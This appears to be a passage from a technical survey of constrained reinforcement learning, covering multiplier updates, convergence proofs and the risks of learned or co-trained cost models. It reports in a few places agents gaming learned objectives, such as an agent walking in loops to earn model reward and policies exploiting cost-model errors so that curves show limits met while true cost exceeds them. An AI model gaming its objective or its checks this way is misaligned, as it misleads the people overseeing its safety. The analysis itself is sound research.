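The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the highest value of the Lagrangian any policy can reach at a given multiplier, and the correct multiplier minimizes it. Without entropy, $D(\lambda)=0.3\lambda+\max(0,1-\lambda)$, which has a kink at 1 where the slope jumps from −0.7 to 0.3. With entropy, the slope is $0.3-p^*(\lambda)$, which changes smoothly and equals zero where the policy exactly meets the limit. Dual descent is gradient descent on this function. It is the ordinary multiplier update, except that the algorithm finds the best response to $\lambda$ before measuring the cost.

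A second regulariser adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ to the dual function. The multiplier update, with step size $\beta$, becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;(1-\beta\mu)\lambda_k+\beta(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

so the multiplier leaks a little toward zero each round. The dual function now curves upward everywhere, and each step closes at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the minimum. Errors made in early rounds fade instead of piling up.

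Both regularisers move the solution. Entropy lowers the reward somewhat, and the leak makes the policy settle at $J_c=d+\mu\lambda$, slightly over the limit. In the two-action example with $\tau=\mu=0.01$, the policy ends at about 0.31 instead of 0.3. A designer can compensate by training against a slightly stricter limit.

If $p$ and $\lambda$ are updated at the same time, the regularisers damp the movement of both. With $\tau=\mu=0.01$, the damping is so weak that the iterates still spiral outward at a step size of 0.1, and they converge only if the step size is below about 0.06. Last-iterate guarantees are slow because a small final error requires weak regularisers, and weaker regularisers require smaller steps.

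The augmented Lagrangian method avoids the bias by adding a quadratic penalty on the excess cost, which is zero at the cost limit. The effective multiplier becomes $\lambda+\beta(J_c-d)$, or zero if that is negative, so the penalty acts as the proportional term in PID control. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* proves that the final policy converges if the algorithm solves the policy problem more accurately in each round. Despite this guarantee, the method performed only about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Safety-Gymnasium.

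### Optimistic updates

Another remedy leaves the objective alone and changes the gradient. An optimistic update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to a guess at the next gradient. In the two-action example, with $x$ and $y$ the distances of $p$ and $\lambda$ from the saddle,

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta(2y_k-y_{k-1}),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta(2x_k-x_{k-1})$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the saddle eventually shrinks by about half a percent per step, or about 27 percent over a full lap. Plain updates make it grow by half a percent per step.

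Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier optimistic, while leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged, can fail to converge. In the two-action example, an optimistic multiplier is nearly the same as adding a proportional term whose strength equals the step size. This adds just enough damping to cancel the outward drift, so the policy and multiplier circle the solution at an almost constant distance.

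The ReLOAD algorithm makes both updates optimistic. Its convergence proof works with occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, so the problem becomes convex. The proof gives no rate for constrained problems, and it doesn't cover the version that trains a neural network policy, where the problem is no longer convex.

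The neural version of ReLOAD still did well in experiments. It keeps a copy of the previous critic to compute the current and previous values on the same samples. Moskovitz and colleagues tested it on five simulated control tasks, each with eight seeds, and scored agents by final reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD had the highest average score on every task, ahead of PID control and a fixed multiplier taken from earlier runs. The walker met its height limit by learning to shuffle forward on its knees. The researchers picked these tasks because ordinary agents oscillate on them, so the results probably overstate the benefit on other tasks. But they also found that an existing benchmark used extreme limits chosen to avoid oscillation, which would hide the benefit.

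*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved explicit convergence rates for two algorithms that update the policy directly, one using the two regularisers and the other using optimistic updates. It compared both with an unmodified primal-dual method and with PID control, all at a step size of 0.1. The unmodified method oscillated, and its last policy broke the constraint. The regularised method oscillated at first, then settled at slightly less than the maximum reward. The optimistic method reached the maximum with almost no oscillation. PID control was also smooth, but its final policy was far from optimal. The shared step size may have suited PID badly, so this is weak evidence against PID, but it shows that a run can settle smoothly on a poor policy.

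### From an inner loop to one policy step

Dual descent requires an inner loop that trains a policy almost to completion before each change of the multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* shows how much of this inner loop is necessary.

In each round the algorithm holds the multiplier fixed and takes $K$ policy steps on the reward minus the weighted cost plus entropy. It then measures the cost return and updates the multiplier. At the largest permitted step size, one policy step is

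$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(Q_\tau(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

where $Q_\tau$ is the future value of that combined signal under the old policy. After the last round, the algorithm fixes the multiplier and trains a policy for it from the original starting point. The "last iterate" in the theorems is this policy, which can differ from the one the loop ended with.

The rates give the number of policy gradient evaluations (computations of an improvement direction) needed to find a policy whose reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most about $\varepsilon$. With a full inner loop and both regularisers, this number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many evaluations. Without the leak on the multiplier, the proven rate is $1/\varepsilon^4$.

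The next theorem sets $K=1$, which turns dual descent into an ordinary primal-dual method with regularisers. The policy no longer reaches the best response, but it can stay close if the multiplier moves slowly. Let $\Phi_t$ measure the gap between the policy and its current best response. With one constraint,

$$\Phi_{t+1}\le\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big(\Phi_t+\frac{2\,|\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)$$

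At $\gamma=0.99$, the policy step is guaranteed to remove only half a percent of the gap, while the change in the multiplier may add to it. The gap is therefore guaranteed to stay small only if the multiplier changes extremely slowly. The proof uses a multiplier step size of order $\varepsilon^4$ and obtains a rate of $1/\varepsilon^5$.

A good starting policy improves this to $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$. A policy step close to the best response roughly squares the error instead of shrinking it by a fixed fraction. If $L_t$ is the largest difference in log-probability between the policy and its best response, then $L_{t+1}$ is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the square of $L_t$ plus a drift term. At $\gamma=0.99$ that factor is 99, so squaring helps only once the error is below about 0.01. The algorithm reaches that range by training longer at the first multiplier, and the number of extra steps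 grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With $K$ policy steps per round, the exponent is $2+3/2^K$, which is 2.75 for two steps and 2.375 for three, so most of the theoretical benefit of an inner loop comes from its first few steps.

The first experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* uses the two-action example. An unmodified primal-dual method oscillated, while the new method converged after 950 rounds and 50 final policy steps. The test is easy because, with only one state, a single policy step reaches the best response exactly, so there is no gap to track. Convergence also doesn't guarantee safety during training. With the experiment's settings and a multiplier that starts at zero, the agent would take the risky action almost every time for about the first 140 rounds.

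A harder test used small grid worlds, including one with 21 states and a chasm to avoid. Each method ran with the best settings found in a search, among those that kept the final violation to at most 0.001. The new method converged fastest, ahead of ReLOAD, the augmented Lagrangian and the regularised method from Ding and colleagues.

The table compares the proven convergence rates for problems small enough that the policy can be stored as a lookup table. It leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. A 2024 method from Müller and colleagues has the slowest rate, as reported in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. "Coverage" means that episodes can begin in any state, which for a driving agent includes the middle of a crash. This is possible in a simulator but not with a physical car.

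| Method | Gradient evaluations | Work when $\varepsilon$ halves | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual descent with inner loop | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times | Near-exact best response in every round |
| One policy step per round | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 times | Very small multiplier steps |
| One policy step, good starting policy | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times | Extra training at the first multiplier |
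| Augmented Lagrangian | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 times | Inner loop, coverage |
| Regularised method, Ding and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 times | One constraint, a minimum probability for every action |
| Optimistic method, Ding and colleagues | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Slightly more | One constraint, coverage, all optimal policies visit states equally often |
| Müller and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times | Episodes of fixed length |

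The optimistic method's rate, which appears to be the best, depends on a problem-specific constant that *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* describes as potentially unbounded. The sources disagree about what the regularised method assumes. Ding and colleagues state that it doesn't need exploratory starting states, while the 2026 comparison lists coverage among its assumptions.

These are worst-case upper bounds, so the exponents don't predict how long a real run will take. None of the rates in the table applies to a general neural network policy. The $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ result extends to policies built from a fixed set of features, provided that the features can represent the value function to within order $\varepsilon^4$, or about 0.0001 for a target of 0.1. The corresponding augmented Lagrangian theorem needs order $\varepsilon^{16}$, which for the same target is near the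 rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

### Methods without a multiplier

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) removes the multiplier. Its algorithm estimates the current policy's cost return before every update. If the estimate exceeds the limit by no more than a small tolerance, the algorithm stores the policy and takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce cost. In the two-action example, $p$ would rise to the limit plus the tolerance and then move back and forth by about one step, because there is no accumulated penalty to carry it further.

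After $T$ updates, the proven bounds on reward shortfall and excess cost are both of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates. Each update requires retraining the critics, for about $T$ steps in the tabular version, which brings the total to roughly $1/\varepsilon^4$ critic steps.

The output is again a random draw from stored policies, so the guarantee does not apply to the last iterate. The mixture is safer than the classical one, however, because a policy is stored only if its estimated cost is below the limit or close to it. When the critics are accurate, no stored policy can exceed the limit by much, so only the reward guarantee relies on averaging. A version of the theorem covers two-layer neural networks, with an extra error proportional to the inverse eighth root of the network's width, so halving that error requires a network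 256 times as wide.

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints. CRPO held the average cost almost exactly at the limits, while the primal-dual method tended to overshoot or undershoot them, even with a tuned multiplier step size. The curves average ten seeds, so they could hide oscillation within individual runs.

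Another approach covers more kinds of policy but does not claim to find the best one. *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that replaces the reward and cost at each step with simple quadratic approximations built from sampled gradients. The algorithm solves the resulting constrained problem exactly and moves the policy part of the way toward the solution. If no policy satisfies the approximate constraint, it minimises the violation instead.

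For a fixed cost, the convergence proof shows that if the policy weights converge, their limit is almost surely a stationary point, where no small change raises the reward to first order without breaking the constraint. The theorem allows nonlinear policies, but a stationary point may be much worse than the best safe policy. The proof also assumes that training either starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint or can't get stuck at one that violates it.

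Yu and colleagues tested the method on a linear control problem with 15 state variables, repeated 50 times. It came within 0.02 percent of the best value after 604 iterations on average, compared with 5,464 for a Lagrangian method. In the run they plot, the policy began outside the limit and took about 100 iterations to get inside it. They state that the algorithm doesn't guarantee safe exploration during training.

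### What the proofs assume about the cost

All of these proofs use the same cost function $c(s,a)$ in every round. In the $K=1$ analysis, the best response changes only because the multiplier changes, and a smaller multiplier step size slows this down. Retraining a cost model would also change the best response, by an amount that this step size doesn't control.

The cost limit is also fixed, and the rates for dual descent and for the methods from Ding and colleagues require some policy whose cost is below that limit by a positive margin. That margin keeps the correct multiplier finite. Ding and colleagues show that the multiplier can't exceed the reward such a policy gives up, divided by its margin. In the two-action example, always playing safe gives up 0.3 in reward and leaves a margin of 0.3, so the bound is 1, which is also the correct multiplier. If the margin shrinks toward zero, the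 bound grows without limit.

The proofs also require accurate values for each policy's future reward and cost. The main theorems in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* assume exact values. Its more general analysis allows errors of at most $\mathcal{E}$ in every state and action, but at the largest policy step size these errors can leave the learned values permanently off by up to $2\mathcal{E}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 20,000 times $\mathcal{E}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. CRPO's analysis requires critics that are accurate with high probability at every update. Yu and colleagues assume that sampled costs vary smoothly with the policy weights.

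These error bounds compare the critic's predictions with the true future value of the given cost function, so they don't cover errors in the cost function itself. If a frozen cost model gives a dangerous state a cost of zero, a critic can predict that model's future costs perfectly, and training can converge as the theorem guarantees, to a policy that visits the dangerous state.

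## What changes when the cost moves with the policy

How far a policy can exceed the true limit depends on how often it visits states that the cost model gets wrong. That frequency changes whenever the policy does, so both frozen and co-trained cost models have this problem. Co-training adds a second problem, because each retraining of the cost model changes the constraint.

### Two error bounds

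Let $c$ be the true cost, $\hat c$ the learned one, and $\nu_\pi(s,a)$ the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The cost return is then $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum\nu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, and the same formula holds for $\hat c$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\big|J_c(\pi)-J_{\hat c}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_\pi}\big|c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\big|$$

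The average covers the states that this policy visits, which may differ from those in the model's training data. Suppose the model is exact except in one corner of the arena, where it predicts a cost of 0 and the true cost is 1. If the policy that gathered the data spent 0.1 percent of its time there, the average error on that data is 0.001, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the model understates that policy's cost return by 0.1. If a new policy spends 5 percent of its time there, the model understates the new policy's cost return by 5. The usual limit of 25 per 1,000 steps is equivalent to a discounted limit of about 2.5, so this error is twice the limit.

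If no state-action pair is more than $B$ times as common under the new policy as under the old one, the error grows by at most a factor of $B$, which is 50 in this example. But if the new policy enters a room the old one never entered, no finite $B$ exists. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) assumes a bound of this kind when the learner has only sampled data.

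Optimisation tends to make errors in the cost model more harmful, because a policy earns more reward by going where the model underestimates the cost. Learned rewards have a similar problem. *Value Internalization* (2024) describes an agent that learned a reward model from a caregiver's feedback and then trained on that model alone. When the reward model was trained on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's reward under the model kept rising while it reached fewer goals. In some cases, the agent earned this reward by walking in loops.

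The second bound compares two successive models, $\hat c_k$ and $\hat c_{k+1}$, on the same policy:

$$\big|J_{\hat c_{k+1}}(\pi)-J_{\hat c_k}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\big|\hat c_{k+1}(s,a)-\hat c_k(s,a)\big|$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, changing the cost by 0.01 in every state changes the cost return by 1. Any policy that meets the limit $d$ under the new model meets the limit $d+\Delta_k$ under the old one, and vice versa. Retraining therefore changes the best attainable reward by no more than moving the limit by $\Delta_k$ would. That change is at most $\Delta_k$ times the larger of the two models' correct multipliers.

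When the cost model changes, the saddle point usually moves by a comparable amount. In the two-action example, if the model's cost for the risky action is $\hat c$ instead of 1, the saddle point is at $p=0.3/\hat c$ and $\lambda=1/\hat c$. Lowering $\hat c$ from 1 to 0.9 moves $p$ from 0.30 to 0.33 and $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.11. Without curvature, though, the best policy can jump. If two routes earn the same reward and have nearly equal costs, a tiny change in the model can switch the best policy entirely from one route to the other.

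Retraining the cost moves the saddle point, so an algorithm that would converge under a fixed cost has to keep following it. Suppose retraining moves the saddle point by $\delta$ per step, and each step of the algorithm closes half a percent of the remaining distance, about the rate of the optimistic updates in the two-action example. The algorithm can then trail the saddle point by as much as $200\,\delta$. With a frozen cost, $\delta$ is zero and training can settle, but the error in the first bound remains. Co-training may reduce that error on the states the policy now visits, but it also moves the saddle point.

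### A retraining example

Suppose engineers re-estimate the cost of the risky action from the latest policy's episodes, and the estimate is $a+bp$. It might rise with $p$ because a cautious policy produces few accidents, so a model trained on its data underrates the danger. The next policy then takes as much risk as the new estimate allows:

$$p_{k+1}=F(p_k)=\frac{0.3}{a+b\,p_k}$$

with a ceiling of 1. Both settings in the table have a fixed point at $p=0.5$. The last column uses the average of all the estimates so far instead of the newest one.

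| Round | $a=0.3$, $b=0.6$ | $a=0$, $b=1.2$ | $a=0$, $b=1.2$, averaged estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.400 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.514 | 0.625 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0.493 | 0.400 | 0.498 |

With $a=0.3$ the sequence settles at 0.5, and with $a=0$ it alternates between 0.4 and 0.625 for ever. There is no noise here, and each round solves its constrained problem exactly, so this oscillation has a different cause from the multiplier's circling. The slope of $F$ at the fixed point $p^*$ explains it. Since $a+bp^*=0.3/p^*$,

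$$F'(p^*)=-\frac{0.3\,b}{(a+bp^*)^2}=-\frac{b\,p^{*2}}{0.3}$$

Each round multiplies a small error by this number. For positive $b$, the sequence converges from nearby starting points if $b\,p^{*2}<0.3$. With $b=0.6$ the left side is 0.15, so the error halves each round and changes sign. With $b=1.2$ the left side is 0.3, and the error never shrinks. Because the fixed point satisfies $ap^*+bp^{*2}=0.3$, the condition is equivalent to $a>0$, so the estimate must rise less than proportionally with $p$. If $a=-0.3$ and $b=1.8$, the swings grow until the policy alternates between 0.2 and 1.

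If the true cost of the risky action is 1, as in the original example, the run that converges to $p=0.5$ ends with a true cost return of 0.5, above the limit of 0.3. The learned cost at that point is 0.6, so the estimated cost return is 0.3 and the training curve shows the policy meeting the limit.

### Retraining as a feedback loop

*Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced a general theory of such loops. The theory covers any predictor whose deployment changes the data that later versions learn from, such as a credit model that leads applicants to alter what they report. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the predictor's weights, $m$ the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ a bound on how fast the loss's gradient changes. Repeated retraining converges if $\varepsilon<m/\beta$, and the paper shows that no weaker condition of this form guarantees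 convergence.

*Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2023) extends the theory to constraints that move. When the objective stays fixed, its condition for convergence is that the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how far the best decision moves when the constraint shifts, and the second is how far the constraint shifts when the decision moves. In the retraining example these are $0.3/\hat c^2$ and $b$, and their product at the fixed point is again $b\,p^{*2}/0.3$. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that the condition is tight using the problem of minimising $x^2$ subject to $x\ge\theta x_t$, where $x_t$ is the previous answer. If $x$ starts above zero, each round multiplies it by $\theta$, so it converges only if $\theta<1$.

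The theorem assumes linear constraints in which the decision changes only the limit. Retraining a cost model changes the cost function itself, so the theorem is a close analogy for safe reinforcement learning but doesn't apply directly. The results on multipliers are still a useful warning. Updating a multiplier by gradient steps required a stricter condition than solving each constrained problem outright. When the objective also depended on the decision, the proof required a minimum step size, because a multiplier that updates too slowly may not keep up with its moving target.

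Mandal and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Each policy $\pi$ induces its own reward $r_\pi$ and its own transition probabilities, and a policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for the environment it induces. A stable policy may not be the best overall. In their one-state example, an agent plays action A with probability $\theta$ and otherwise plays B. The rewards are $\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta$ for A and $\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$ for B. Always playing B is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. Playing A a quarter of the time earns $\tfrac12+\epsilon/8$, but it isn't stable, because an agent that took those rewards as fixed would switch to B.

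They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a quadratic penalty on the visit frequencies of strength

$$\omega>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ measure how strongly rewards and transitions react to the policy. A co-trained cost in an otherwise fixed simulator changes only the reward side, through the combined signal $r-\lambda\hat c$, so $\varepsilon_p=0$. Even then, with 100 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_r=0.01$, the penalty must exceed 2.4 million, which would outweigh any ordinary reward. The theorem therefore shows that a weak enough reaction suffices, but it doesn't help in choosing settings.

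The experiments in the same paper needed much less. A learner steered an actor through a grid world where other agents could overrule its moves and adjusted to each new policy. With a penalty of 1, retraining failed to converge when the other agents responded very sharply. When they responded more gently, it converged once the penalty was large enough, and larger penalties made it converge faster. Gradient updates also converged with small steps but diverged with large ones.

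If the reaction is abrupt, there may be no stable policy. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall a case where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the newest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. They prove that a random mixture over the successive models is still stable, however the data react, if the learning algorithm has low regret. Low regret means that over the whole run the algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed model in hindsight. Predicting the average of all past outcomes has low regret in this case, and the predictions approach ½. The last column of the retraining table works for a similar reason, which is an argument for keeping old episodes in a cost model's training set.

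Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks how much of this survives when actions have long-term consequences. The answer depends on what moves. If the policy changes the transition probabilities, some environments have no stable mixture at all. If it changes only the rewards, a simple algorithm that shifts probability toward actions with higher estimated values reaches a stable mixture, even when the rewards jump. The gap is at most

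$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}}$$

after $T$ rounds with $A$ actions. This is encouraging for co-trained costs, but slow. With two actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound needs about 35 million rounds to fall to 1, on returns of up to 100. The theorem also has no cost limit, and its guarantee covers the mixture, which has the same drawbacks as the mixtures in the fixed-cost proofs. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that one can turn a stable mixture of predictors into a single stable predictor, but only if the objective is well conditioned and similar predictors induce similar data.

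### Costs that depend on how often a state is visited

So far, retraining has held each new cost estimate fixed while updating the policy. But the cost of the risky action might rise with $p$, as on a road where each extra car makes driving more dangerous for the others. If that cost is $a+bp$, the cost return is $ap+bp^2$, and its slope is $a+2bp$. Retraining uses a slope of only $a+bp$, which leaves out the effect of slightly more risk-taking on the cost of the risks the agent already takes.

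*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue et al., 2021) analyses objectives of this kind. In a convex MDP, the goal is to find the policy that minimises a convex function $f(\nu_\pi)$ of its visit frequencies. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case where $f$ is linear, and a CMDP also fits the framework. At each iteration, the algorithm sets the cost to $\nabla f(\bar\nu_k)$, the gradient of $f$ at the average visit frequencies so far, so the effective cost of a state depends on how often past policies visited it. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then update the policy.

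In general, no fixed reward can replace this moving one. Any fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but every deterministic policy may fail when the goal is to spread visits as evenly as possible. If the cost and policy updates both have low regret, the average visit frequencies of the policies converge with an error of order $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, although the individual policies may not converge.

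Convergence can still be proved when the cost moves with the policy, provided the cost moves as the gradient of one fixed convex function. A retrained network seldom meets this condition, which requires, for instance, that more visits to state X change the estimated cost of state Y exactly as much as more visits to Y change the estimated cost of X. Convexity also rules out a cost that falls as risky behaviour becomes common, which might happen if human labellers get used to what they see.

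*PARL* (2023) similarly argues that the usual way to fit a reward model to human feedback has the wrong objective, because it ignores the policy's role in determining which behaviour people judge. PARL instead treats reward learning as the outer level of a two-level problem and accounts for how the policy will respond. However, *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most analyses of such problems assume the policy has no constraint to satisfy.

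### Bounds for costs that drift

Another line of work measures how much the cost changes without assuming why. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, add up the changes in reward, cost and transitions from one episode to the next. Their primal-dual method restarts its estimates periodically so that old data don't bias them. For small problems in which some policy always meets the constraint by a margin, both the lost reward and the total violation over $M$ episodes grow as $M^{2/3}(B_\Delta+B_*)^{1/3}$, where $B_\Delta$ is the total change and $B_*$ is how much the best policy changes. The algorithm requires both quantities in advance, and its total violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

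Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues drop both conditions in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024). They count only the violations because, as they put it, avoiding a collision doesn't repair an earlier crash. They bound both lost reward and violation after $T$ episodes by a term of order $\sqrt T+C$, up to logarithmic factors. The corruption $C$ is the total distance between the costs that occurred and the single fixed cost function that fits them best (or the same quantity for rewards, if larger).

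This measure separates the two runs in the retraining example well. When the estimates settle at 0.6, their distances from 0.6 add up to about 0.125 over the entire run, however long it is, and the drift hardly matters. When they alternate between 0.48 and 0.75, the distance averages 0.135 per round, so $C$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound by Ding and Lavaei also becomes linear in that case. (Costs that an adversary chooses can force this outcome on any algorithm.)

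Even a good bound of this kind has two limitations when the cost model is trained alongside the policy. The bound compares the learner with the best fixed policy for the costs that occurred, but that policy would have produced different episodes and therefore a different cost model. Both the reward comparison and the violation count also use the learned cost, so if the cost model gradually becomes more lenient, the learner can satisfy the bound while true collisions increase.

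### Separate learning speeds

The usual way to prove convergence for several coupled learners is to give them different speeds. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) explains that if one variable's step sizes shrink faster than another's, it becomes the slower of the two. In the long run, the fast variable moves as though the slow one were fixed, and the slow variable moves as though the fast one had already converged. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) uses three speeds, with the critic fastest, the policy next and the multiplier slowest.

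A learned safety function also needs a place in this order of update speeds. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) updates it more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier, and proves convergence to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of the constrained problem.

Slowing the cost model certainly helps in the retraining example. Suppose each round moves the estimate only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its new value, while the policy and multiplier adapt fully. The error then changes by a factor of

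$$1-\alpha\Big(1+\frac{b\,p^{*2}}{0.3}\Big)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the error in the run that alternated forever now shrinks by a fifth each round. The run with growing swings also converges locally, and its error shrinks by a quarter each round.

But separate speeds can't make up for a bad resting point. When labellers grow used to risk, so that the estimate is $0.8-0.6p$, the order from *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* gives two resting points at $\lambda=2$. An agent that never takes the risky action stays cautious because the penalty would be 1.6, more than the reward of 1, while an agent that always takes it continues because the penalty is only 0.4. If training starts at the cautious point, the cost return is zero, so the multiplier falls. Once the multiplier is below 1.25, the risky action becomes worthwhile, the estimate falls to 0.2, and the estimated cost return stays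 under the limit of 0.3. Training ends smoothly with an agent that always takes the risky action, at a true cost return of 1.

The theorems exclude this case by assumption. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that, for each fixed value of the slow variable, the fast variable has a unique equilibrium that it approaches from any starting point, and that the slow variable then has such an equilibrium too.

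### Where deep networks fall outside the theory

Neural networks generally fail this uniqueness condition, since many different weight settings fit the same data and training can stop at any of them. They also lack the curvature that the retraining theorems need. Mandal and colleagues get this curvature by optimising visit frequencies directly, in a table with one entry per state and action. Mandal and Radanović (2024) found in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* that even with a fixed set of features, the regularised objective was no longer strongly concave, so they needed a different proof. Mandal and colleagues warn that a stable policy might not exist with general function approximation.

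The assumption that the learned cost reacts weakly and smoothly to policy changes is harder to judge. Two cost networks trained on nearly the same episodes may agree closely on those episodes but differ widely in states that neither has seen, and a new policy may enter those states. A smooth reaction on the old data is therefore weak evidence of how far the constraint will move for the next policy. Thresholds, such as a rule that labels an episode unsafe above a certain score, can also make the cost jump.

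The timescale proofs also require the ratio of the step sizes to go to zero, but deep reinforcement learning commonly uses constant or similarly decaying learning rates, so the slower learner trains against a faster one that has not quite converged. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the result for reward models trained jointly with the policy. An immature reward model gives noisy rewards that hold back the policy, and a poor policy supplies poor data to the reward model. A clipped linear reward function stabilised training on a range of tasks by reducing the effect of the model's noise on the policy, without slowing either learner. The tasks had no cost limit, so it is unclear how well clipping would work for a safety cost, where cutting off the largest values could hide the worst accidents.

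## Predicting future cost with a critic that must follow the policy

A cost critic has to follow the policy even when the cost function is fixed. In the Bellman equation for cost,

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_c^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

the future cost of an action equals its immediate cost plus the discounted future cost of the policy's next action. That next action $a'$ comes from $\pi$, so every policy has its own correct $Q_c^\pi$.

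How far the correct answer moves depends on the cost advantage, $A_c^\pi(s,a)=Q_c^\pi(s,a)-V_c^\pi(s)$. A positive value means that the action is more costly than expected in that state, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If training replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$, the cost return changes by

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu_{\pi'}}\big[A_c^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

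At $\gamma=0.99$, an average cost advantage of 0.01 raises the cost return by 1. If the cost function is fixed, engineers can check the critic against the costs of fresh episodes. If the cost function is learned alongside the policy, it also produces the costs used in that check, so the check can reveal errors in the critic but not in the learned cost function.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong penalty

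Suppose the policy's true cost return is 24, the limit is 25 and the critic predicts 29, all on the same discounted scale. If the multiplier update uses the critic, $\lambda$ rises by $4\eta_\lambda$, whereas the true cost would have lowered it by $\eta_\lambda$. The higher multiplier pushes the policy to give up reward for safety, although it already meets the limit. If the critic's error stays at +5, the multiplier stops rising only when the critic predicts 25, at a true cost return of 20, which leaves a fifth of the permitted cost unused.

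In the reverse case, the true cost return is 29 and the critic predicts 24. The multiplier falls, the policy takes more risk, and training can settle at a true cost return of 30. A plot of the critic's prediction would show the policy exactly at the limit.

A constant error therefore acts like a different cost limit, and training can be steady around it. A delay is worse for stability. In the two-action example with steps of 0.1, the swings grew by 37 percent per lap, but they grow by about 86 percent if the multiplier receives each cost one step late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the penalty can lag behind the policy when cost estimates are delayed. Smoothing adds delay too. In a driving application, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives its PID controller a moving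 average of cost estimates from small batches. The average reduces noise but makes the controller react later when the policy changes.

Updating the multiplier from measured episode costs, as *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) does for its SAC baseline, keeps critic errors out of the multiplier. The critic then affects only the policy update. A constant error does no harm there because it adds the same amount to every action's predicted cost. Errors in the critic's slope with respect to the action still matter, because the slope determines which actions look safer.

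### Where the errors come from

The critic trains toward the target $c+\gamma Q_c(s',a')$, which contains its own prediction for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it spreads an error in one state to the states that lead to it. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.05 in every target adds up to 5, so the critic would predict 29 when the true value is 24.

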